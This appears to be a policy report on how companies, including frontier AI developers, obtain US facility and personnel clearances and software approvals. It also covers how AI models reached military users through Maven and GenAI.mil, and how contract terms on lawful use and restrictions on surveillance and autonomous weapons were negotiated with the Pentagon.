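A proxy agreement takes most control of a company away from its owner. The three proxy holders must be American residents with no previous connection to the company or its owner. They run the business and need the owner's consent only for steps such as a merger, a bankruptcy or the sale of a substantial part of the assets. The company must also be able to survive on its own. A foreign group that wants to combine its American subsidiary's research with its own would probably prefer a special security agreement, despite its limits on access.

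DCSA can find that a company is under foreign influence even if it has no foreign shareholders. US federal regulations (eCFR) treat ownership separately from control or influence, and the remedies for influence include independent directors with specific oversight duties. *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, by the security consultancy ISI, describes a "special board resolution" that DCSA bases on these rules and that requires much more than the short resolution in the table.

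The review of foreign ownership and influence continues while the company is cleared. Companies have 30 days to report a significant change, and at a meeting in March 2026 an industry representative asked DCSA for more time, according to ISOO's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). A start-up that raises money every year therefore has to consider its clearance each time it chooses an investor or gives up a board seat.

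### Clearing the people

DCSA publishes no average time for clearing a company, but it does for people. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports the agency's 2026 averages for contractors' staff:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision takes longer than the investigation at both levels. Older figures often described only the fastest cases, so the new averages alone don't prove that the process has slowed.

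These clearances are for US citizens. A foreign national with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, but not to top secret information. Vetting continues after a clearance is granted, through automatic checks of criminal and other records. An unresolved alert from these checks can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and employers complained to DCSA that they could not reliably tell how long alerts take to resolve.

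### The circle that traps start-ups

To get a clearance, a company has to show that it needs classified information, but it may need a clearance to find out which classified needs its product could meet. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* calls this a "catch-22" and notes that it favours established contractors, which already have cleared staff and buildings.

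A sponsor can request clearance for a company before it wins a contract, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024) defines a "classified contract" to include bidding and negotiation. But DCSA rejects the request if bidders don't need classified information at that stage. A start-up that wants to learn about the military's secret problems before deciding what to build has no bid on which to base a request.

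DIU is trying to remove this obstacle through its Bridge Program. In September 2026 its head, Sarah Pearson, announced that DIU would sponsor selected companies and hold their clearances for "north of one year" (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The competition, called CLASS ACT, opened two weeks later, on 24 September. The 36-month pilot sponsors companies for top secret clearance before any classified contract exists. Companies apply with a paper of no more than five pages, due by 13 October.

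The first round was for companies that make sensors or weapons against uncrewed vessels and aircraft at sea. According to Holland & Knight, a company needed:

- a product at TRL 7 or above;
- at least $10 million in equity funding, none of it from "adversarial" sources;
- at least $2 million in annual revenue;
- key managers who are all US citizens;
- some record of government awards or of tests in which officials collected data.

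These conditions exclude the newest companies, for which the circular requirement is hardest to escape. The payment can be as low as $2,500, so the main benefit is the clearance. A parallel track offers clearances to investment firms with at least $100 million to invest, in the hope that they will support companies while they wait for a budget. The clearances would also give these firms knowledge of military priorities that other investors lack.

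By late October DIU's *Open Pathways* page showed no open competition under the Bridge Program, and DIU does not appear to have announced any winners. Pearson would not say how many years of sponsorship she had in mind, but the length matters. If DIU sponsors a company for 18 months and no other office has given it a classified contract by then, the company may lose its clearance before the purchase it was waiting for gets through the two-year budget cycle.

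DCSA still decides each case. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said that a new process for start-ups had cut the time to clear a company by a factor of five to six, because DCSA now handles staff, premises and other requirements in parallel and uses AI to sort cases. He gave no starting figure in days, which makes the claim harder to judge, since a company's clearance depends on its managers' clearances, and those still take more than six months on average. The gain may come partly from interim clearances, or from picking companies whose managers already have clearances.

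CLASS ACT was preceded by BRIDGES, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA sponsored 19 companies as a group and gave them secure rooms and quarterly meetings with officials, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm. The Space Force extended this approach in October 2026 with a scheme called ACES, which may speed up the paperwork. However, ExecutiveGov's *SSC's COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES* reports that companies must find a government sponsor with a classified need before they can join.

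### Approving the software

An authorisation to operate is a senior official's decision to accept the risk a system poses to the network. The company documents how it protects the system, an assessor tests those protections, and the official then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses. Approvals usually last up to three years. Each covers one system in one setting, so a company with an Air Force approval may have to persuade the Army to accept the same evidence.

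For cloud services the Pentagon grades the sensitivity of the data by impact level:

| Impact level | Data |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical data with limits on who may see it |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems |
| 6 | Secret information |

The official scale no longer includes levels 1 and 3, and it has no level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "Level 7" a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon used the term in May 2026 when it announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on networks at levels 6 and 7. It did not say when the models would be available, and some of the companies were still settling their contracts. These agreements allow the companies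 to proceed, but a model may still need approval on each system.

The Pentagon first approves a cloud provider's data centres at a given level, and the office that wants the software then approves the software separately. A developer that uses an approved cloud inherits most of its physical and network protection and so has much less to document. Start-ups don't always need approval before they bid. One DIU competition, for software to manage equipment that uses radio frequencies, required only "a clear pathway" to levels 5 and 6.

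DIU's *Bridge Program* page promises approvals "within weeks" for its own projects, with heavy use of AI. Elsewhere, companies commonly wait months, and sometimes more than a year. Better software for writing the approval documents will not remove officials' incentive to ask for another test, since they are unlikely to be blamed for asking but will have to answer for approving a system that an enemy later breaks into.

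A contractor's own computers come under a different scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon began writing it into contracts in November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years. A company that holds controlled unclassified information generally needs level 2, which means meeting the 110 requirements of the federal standard NIST SP 800-171. Some companies may assess themselves, while others must hire an accredited assessor. The Defense Innovation Unit required the same standard for its space-threat software. A company that handles only unclassified information needs this certification but not a facility clearance, and start-ups that miss the distinction can waste months.

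### Britain

Britain also requires a company to have a sponsor, either the Ministry of Defence or a contractor that already has clearance. Sponsorship is generally for work at Secret or above. The clearance, which many people still call "List X", is tied more closely to particular sites than the American one. Staff usually need a Security Check for secret material and Developed Vetting for top secret. For a Security Check, vetting officials normally look for about five years' residence in the country. They do not always require British citizenship, so a foreign researcher might qualify for secret work in Britain but not in the United States. For software, the ministry has moved since 2023 from a one-off approval to a policy called Secure by Design, which makes the project team responsible for security throughout the system's life.

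### A frontier AI developer with foreign staff and investors

Frontier AI developers employ many researchers from abroad and have taken money from foreign investors, but neither necessarily bars them from secret networks. SoftBank of Japan and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI, and the state funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic.

Researchers don't need security clearances to train a general model, because the work doesn't require classified information. The company trains the model outside the closed network and then copies the finished weights into it. Only the people who install, adapt and repair the model there need clearances. A developer with a thousand researchers might manage with a couple of dozen cleared engineers.

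Faults are harder to fix on a classified network. If the model starts to give bad answers about a secret document, the researchers who know it best can't look at the document or the answer. A cleared engineer has to reproduce the fault with unclassified text and send them that. Updates are also slow, since each new version has to be carried in, scanned and often approved again. If the developer replaces its model every few months, the military's copy may be a version or two behind. If the military adapts the model with secret data, the adapted weights generally become secret too, so the developer can't use the improvement for its other customers.

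Investors can be a harder problem, and it depends on their rights as much as on the size of their stake. Suppose an American developer has 15% foreign capital. Remedies usually begin at 5%, and stakes that fall short of control usually need only a board resolution or a security control agreement, unless the investor has something extra such as a veto over board decisions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation*. On that basis, the same 15% could lead to quite different results:

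| How foreigners hold the 15% | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Five unconnected funds from allied countries, 3% each, no special rights | Disclosure, perhaps nothing more |
| One allied fund, no right to a board seat | Board resolution |
| The same fund with a board seat | Security control agreement |
| The same fund with a veto over board decisions | A heavier remedy, or pressure to give up the veto |
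| A fund linked to the Chinese state | Possibly no acceptable remedy |

DCSA could reach a different view in any of these cases. The developer would also have to declare its foreign revenue. If it sells subscriptions around the world, that revenue will often exceed the form's 15% threshold, even if every shareholder is American.

Clearing the people takes longest, at least by the published figures. If the managers file on day 45 and the engineers can't apply until the company is cleared, then at average speeds the managers would have top secret clearances around day 288 and the engineers around day 531, almost a year and a half after DCSA accepted the sponsorship. For secret clearances, the same calculation gives about day 439. An interim facility clearance could shorten this, but DCSA has complete discretion over granting one and expects a company to deal with any foreign ownership first.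 The developer therefore has reason to resolve the 15% foreign stake before anything else.

A developer whose model runs in an approved cloud can get its software approved while its staff wait for security clearance. A start-up that has to build its own classified computing system might find that software approval takes longer than staff clearance.

While it waits for clearance, a developer can serve military staff on unclassified systems such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. It can also supply its model through a cleared company, as Anthropic did when Claude ran on classified networks inside Palantir's software. A cleared partner may be able to sponsor the developer for its own clearance. Hiring engineers and a security officer who already have clearances probably saves the most time. A cleared company is not allowed to use its clearance in advertising, but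 it may advertise jobs that require one.

A company can start the paperwork before it has a sponsor. Fletcher's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* recommends early planning, and the company can draw up its ownership chart, explain its foreign ties and choose a security officer at this stage. This is also the best time to deal with investors' vetoes. An investor who wants to join a funding round may give up a veto for fairly little in return, but one who already holds it and knows that a military contract depends on it can ask for a lot more.

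## How frontier AI models reach military users

Frontier AI developers mostly reached armed forces without going through an innovation hub. Hubs find companies that officers don't know and introduce them to buyers with budgets. The Pentagon already knew about ChatGPT. Google has products in DIU's catalogue, but its Gemini models came in through the Pentagon's AI office. Several developers first had to deal with their own published rules against some or all military work.

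### Dropping the bans

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking it to stop, and a few resigned. That June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

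OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. It still banned using its models to develop weapons or harm others, but said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA. Anthropic made exceptions that June so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

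Google's employees protested again in 2026, when more than 600 signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Google signed anyway, and the contract gives it no right to veto lawful military decisions. A spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could leave Maven in 2018 with few consequences, but by 2026 its rivals had all accepted military work, which probably weakened the employees' position.

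### Direct awards and resale

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Its announcement gave no figure for what the Pentagon had committed. According to CDAO (2025), the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself. The office bought under its own authority, so it did not need DIU to run a competition. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes the four awards as OTAs, the same legal form that DIU uses.

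Some staff could already use such models through other companies' software. The Army's workspace, built on a product called Ask Sage, gave the regional commands and the Joint Staff a choice of models. Other models were available in the Pentagon's data platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Claude became available on classified networks this way.

Cloud providers also resell models. Microsoft, for instance, offers OpenAI's models in its government cloud. Selling this way saves a developer time on clearances and approvals, but the developer loses much of its contact with users and depends on the reseller to pass its rules on to them.

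Developers often use several channels at once. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic by October 2026. An Anthropic agreement that month lets agencies in the rest of the US government buy Claude from the company, from resellers and eventually from the big cloud platforms, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

### Eight companies on classified networks

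Only some of the eight companies in the Pentagon's classified-network agreements of 1 May 2026 are known mainly for their AI models.

| Companies | What they mainly supply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) | The proprietary models ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | Chips and open models from NVIDIA; Reflection is a start-up that NVIDIA backs |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud computing, including access to other developers' models |

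Breaking Defense reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was referring to Anthropic, the only one of the four companies from July 2025 missing from the new list.

The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no contract values, delivery dates or list of models. Its only description of the terms is the phrase "lawful operational use". Some of these gaps existed because contracts were still under negotiation, but the gaps remained two months later, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Warren (2026) complains that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts despite earlier requests. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, whether their terms were identical, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which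 had yet to release a model.

Warren also objected to the Pentagon's evidence that AI was helping, which consisted almost entirely of usage figures from GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform.

### GenAI.mil and office work

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 for about three million military staff, civilians and contractors. Gemini was the only model at first. Hegseth told staff they could use it to write documents and do research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. It had planned to add Claude as well, until its dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

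The number of people who had used GenAI.mil grew from 1.3 million in May to almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of everyone eligible, but it includes people who tried it only once. The May announcement also mentioned "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Divided among 1.3 million people, that is an average of 15 to 76 prompts each, or at most about four a week. A few heavy users could account for most of them.

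Much of what military users do with these models is ordinary work. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can build templates for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. Officials have boasted of using the service to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

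Other examples are closer to operations. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, described an agent that his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. It cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time to write a "spot report", a short account of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports both figures from a conference talk. The team was describing its own best projects, and Hetrick gave no error rates. Someone still needs to check the faster spot reports for them to be an improvement.

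At the same event, a manager from the software company Broadcom described a risk particular to this kind of tool. Maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans might each be harmless enough to keep on an unclassified system, but a model that reads all of them could work out which units will be unfit to fight in two months, which would be valuable information for an enemy.

The Pentagon has little capacity of its own to oversee all this. Its responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April, according to a GAO audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

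### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, once limited to drone footage, now combines more than 150 sources of data into one picture. Commanders use it to plan operations, choose targets and track strikes. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day.

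Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest", support decisions and speed up operations. They wrote this in June, three months after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic, and described the use as continuing. A point of interest is presumably a place that an analyst should look at, not yet a target, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has publicly described how a point of interest becomes a target.

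There is little doubt that Maven sped up targeting. People involved in a later Pentagon investigation said that work on target lists that used to take staff hours took several minutes with the system. That speed did not necessarily help to win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Central Command had reportedly struck most of the targets on its list by July, but the conflict was still going on in late November.

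AI could give officers more time for each decision, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Project Maven, expects ambitious officers to use that time to make more decisions instead. He has also warned that putting Claude into the system could dilute human judgment.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said that nobody will ever be able to say what happened. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

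The fullest account so far is a Bloomberg investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who describe a series of smaller failures:

- The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the database behind the target list still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures had shown a separate school there since about 2017.
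- An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database.
- The site went into Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. The officials did not know why.
- Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

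Palantir answers that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but add that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that the check was feasible, but doesn't show that the old version malfunctioned.

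Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies and that he thought its principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. It is hard to see how he could be sure of that without knowing what happened. He could say only that Anthropic's rules allow its models to support targeting if a human makes the final decision, and that American procedure requires a human to make it.

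Nobody has shown publicly that Claude, or any language model, selected the school or described it wrongly. The known error was an outdated label in a database, which could have misled planners even without AI. The less direct argument against AI is that the software let planners move so fast that nobody checked properly, and that some of them assumed the software was checking. The officials' account supports this argument, but they could not say whether the missing civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake.

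United Nations investigators held the United States responsible for the strike. They found that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, points out that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them.

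### Supply to other countries' forces

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris-based AI developer, covering the armed services and several public research bodies. The models run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral releases the weights of many of its models, so a customer can keep using them even if its relations with the company break down. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has probably made that look like a sensible precaution to French officials.

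Britain relies more on American firms. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that covers planning and targeting, and it has a contract with Google Cloud for a computing system cut off from the internet. The government's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI lists defence and security among the areas to explore, but it is voluntary and does not commit either side to a purchase.

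China's armed forces may not need an agreement with a developer that publishes its model weights, because anyone can download them and the developer has no practical way to stop an army from using them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's licence forbade military use. In 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders and patents referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, and that a state-owned arms maker had shown a vehicle that used them. Tenders and patents record what an army would like to have, so they are weak evidence of what its units use.

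### How buying a model differs from buying equipment

GAO examined 13 federal AI purchases in detail, four of them by the Pentagon, including Maven. The sample isn't representative, and all the contracts were signed before the July 2025 awards. But officials across the agencies faced much the same problems, most of which would apply to buying a frontier model.

Agencies mostly bought AI as a service, because they had to keep checking it. An army can test a radar on delivery and expect it to work the same way a year later if technicians maintain it, but an AI model's reliability can fall over time, a problem known as drift. The weights of a language model normally stay fixed after training, so drift in military use would come mainly from new kinds of data or from the developer replacing one version with another. In either case, earlier test results may no longer be a good guide to performance.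 Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no universal tests for AI exist yet.

Prices are also hard to predict. The Army wanted AI to help a new combat vehicle find targets, and one supplier proposed a licence fee of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet this would have cost more than $500 million annually, on top of the vehicles, and the Army refused. Other officials said that buyers budget for training a model but forget the computing power needed to run it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, chose to pay by usage for its own chatbot service because it expected most employees to use it little. Judging by GenAI.mil's figures, paying by usage would make sense for the Pentagon too.

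A buyer also has to settle who owns the model's output. The federal disaster agency had software that assessed storm damage from aerial pictures, but it could not share the results with state governments because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. An intelligence staff that wants to pass a model's summary to an ally could have the same problem.

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly, and officials then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They have since written performance measures into the follow-on contracts, and they try several suppliers on small contracts before committing to a large one. Other buyers may not know about this, because none of the four agencies required its officials to record such lessons. GAO recommended that all four require this, including for contract clauses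 that had worked well, and they agreed.

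## Agreeing the terms of use

Frontier AI developers now accept most military work, but they disagree with the Pentagon about a fairly small set of lawful uses. An any-lawful-use clause lets the customer use a model for any lawful purpose, while a use restriction forbids named uses, even lawful ones. Anthropic insisted on two use restrictions, its talks with the Pentagon broke down, and the Pentagon excluded it. Its main rivals accepted the any-lawful-use clause, in most cases with some added wording about the same two uses.

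### The order of January 2026

The Pentagon was already asking for the clause in autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It told the company to drop all its restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this among the undisputed facts of Anthropic's lawsuit.

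On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth turned the request into policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, ordering the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the speech that launched the strategy, he said that responsible AI now meant truthful AI that the Pentagon used securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

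The memorandum does not define "any lawful use", and the wording has varied since. OpenAI's contract uses "all lawful purposes", Google's uses "any lawful government purpose", and the Pentagon's May announcement of eight agreements uses "lawful operational use". These may all mean the same thing, but a company offered one of them should ask what it covers.

Another part of the same policy requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and in October 2026 the Pentagon issued model contract language for it. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials may ask contractors for their acceptable use policies and adapt the wording to each purchase. If they ask early, a disagreement over use restrictions could emerge before anyone has spent months on a proposal.

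### Anthropic's two exceptions

Before the dispute, the Pentagon's users worked under a policy that Anthropic had written for them. According to the court's order, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that the emails released in court show Amodei holding to both limits throughout.

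In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives different reasons for the two limits. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which he defines as those that select and attack targets with no human in the loop, because today's models are not reliable enough. He accepts partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and thinks that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He says the Pentagon did not take up an offer of joint research to improve the models' reliability. He objects to mass surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, so a more reliable model would not remove that objection.

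Neither his statement nor American law defines "mass domestic surveillance", so much was left to settle in the drafting. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a newsletter post by thezvi that relies partly on private sources, gives the most detail. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, proposed a promise to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. The Pentagon might have had a good reason for the exception, since an enemy could capture an override, but it would make the promise hard to enforce.

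By the end, according to the same post, the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate", and Anthropic was willing to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on wiretapping for intelligence. They still disagreed about analysing large amounts of commercial and public data on Americans. thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* quotes the journalist Ross Andersen, who also reported that the Pentagon wanted to do this analysis. If these accounts are right, the real disagreement was much narrower than the public one about who runs the military.

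### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published some of the clauses the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The contract is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

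An amendment that OpenAI announced on 2 March bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon "understands" this to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data it has bought. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Lawyers and policy specialists whom thezvi quotes mostly saw the amendment as an improvement, but noted that intent is harder to prove than carelessness and that the amendment did nothing about autonomous weapons.

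OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It bases this mainly on how it supplies the model, which is only through the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared engineers involved. The next section examines whether such measures work. Anthropic's two prohibitions were stricter, judging only by the published wording.

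Google's contract is classified, so its terms are known only from press reports. The Next Web quotes a sentence under which Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for weapons that act autonomously, which covers choosing targets as well. The sentence ends with a condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it applies to both uses, the sentence permits domestic mass surveillance with human oversight.

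Google also agreed to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", as 9to5Google reports, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its filters. Google calls giving access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. It has also refused some work without relying on a contract clause. It withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

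xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, as a Pentagon official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

| Developer | Basic permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer, which the Pentagon refused) | All lawful uses except two | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous lethal weapons |
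| OpenAI (as amended in March) | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control; cloud only |
| Google (press reports) | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance, perhaps unless a human oversees it | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
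| xAI (press reports) | "All lawful use" | No exception reported | No exception reported |

### Does Anthropic forbid battlefield management?

On 20 November 2026 Michael gave a broader account of Anthropic's terms, telling CNBC that the company did not allow its software to be used for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026). He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

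He is largely right about the public terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect eight days before the interview, bans developing weapons and software for targeting or fire control. It also lists battlefield management, but as an example of tracking people without their consent. An older policy put the phrase in a similar clause. This part of the ban therefore seems to be aimed at tracking individuals on a battlefield, and it is less clear whether it would stop a headquarters from using Claude to track its own fuel.

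The public policy also lets Anthropic agree different terms with governments. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), an Anthropic help page dated 16 March, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow, and says that its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations remain. This supports Michael, but it fits poorly with the court's finding that the Pentagon's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations in January. The page probably describes what Anthropic offers governments in general, not what it had agreed with the Pentagon.

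According to the court, Anthropic had agreed by the end of the talks to drop all but two of its restrictions, and neither of those covered battlefield management or weapons development. The Pentagon had also used Claude inside Maven to support targeting. Michael's description therefore fits the terms for ordinary customers but not the offer the Pentagon turned down.

Part of his argument about suppliers still holds. A missile maker that buys Claude as an ordinary business customer has to follow the public terms, because the exceptions are for government customers. But the clause the Pentagon asked for in 2025 would have covered its contractors too, and Anthropic's objections to it were about the two uses.

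### What "lawful" covers

A contract that allows every lawful use depends on several kinds of rule, some much easier to change than others. OpenAI's contract names most of the important rules.

| Rule | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Searches and seizures by the government | The courts, by interpretation, or a constitutional amendment |
| FISA and the National Security Act | Wiretapping for intelligence; the structure and duties of the intelligence agencies | Congress |
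| Executive Order 12333 | How the intelligence agencies operate | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in weapons | The Pentagon |

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch the weapon, without approving each target. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* compares the directive's wording with OpenAI's similar commitment.

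The directive requires realistic testing, and most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Hegseth's January memorandum also directed Michael, the under secretary for research, to set up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute, and it lists testing among the areas where the Pentagon should remove obstacles. It is unclear whether the board could waive any part of the directive, but Michael had some power over the rules that determined which uses were lawful while he was asking Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses".

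OpenAI says this problem doesn't arise because its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this for only one rule, the directive, which it cites by date in a sentence about testing. It refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates, and those phrases would normally include later changes. Most of the lawyers whose opinions thezvi had seen also doubted that the contract excluded later changes to the law.

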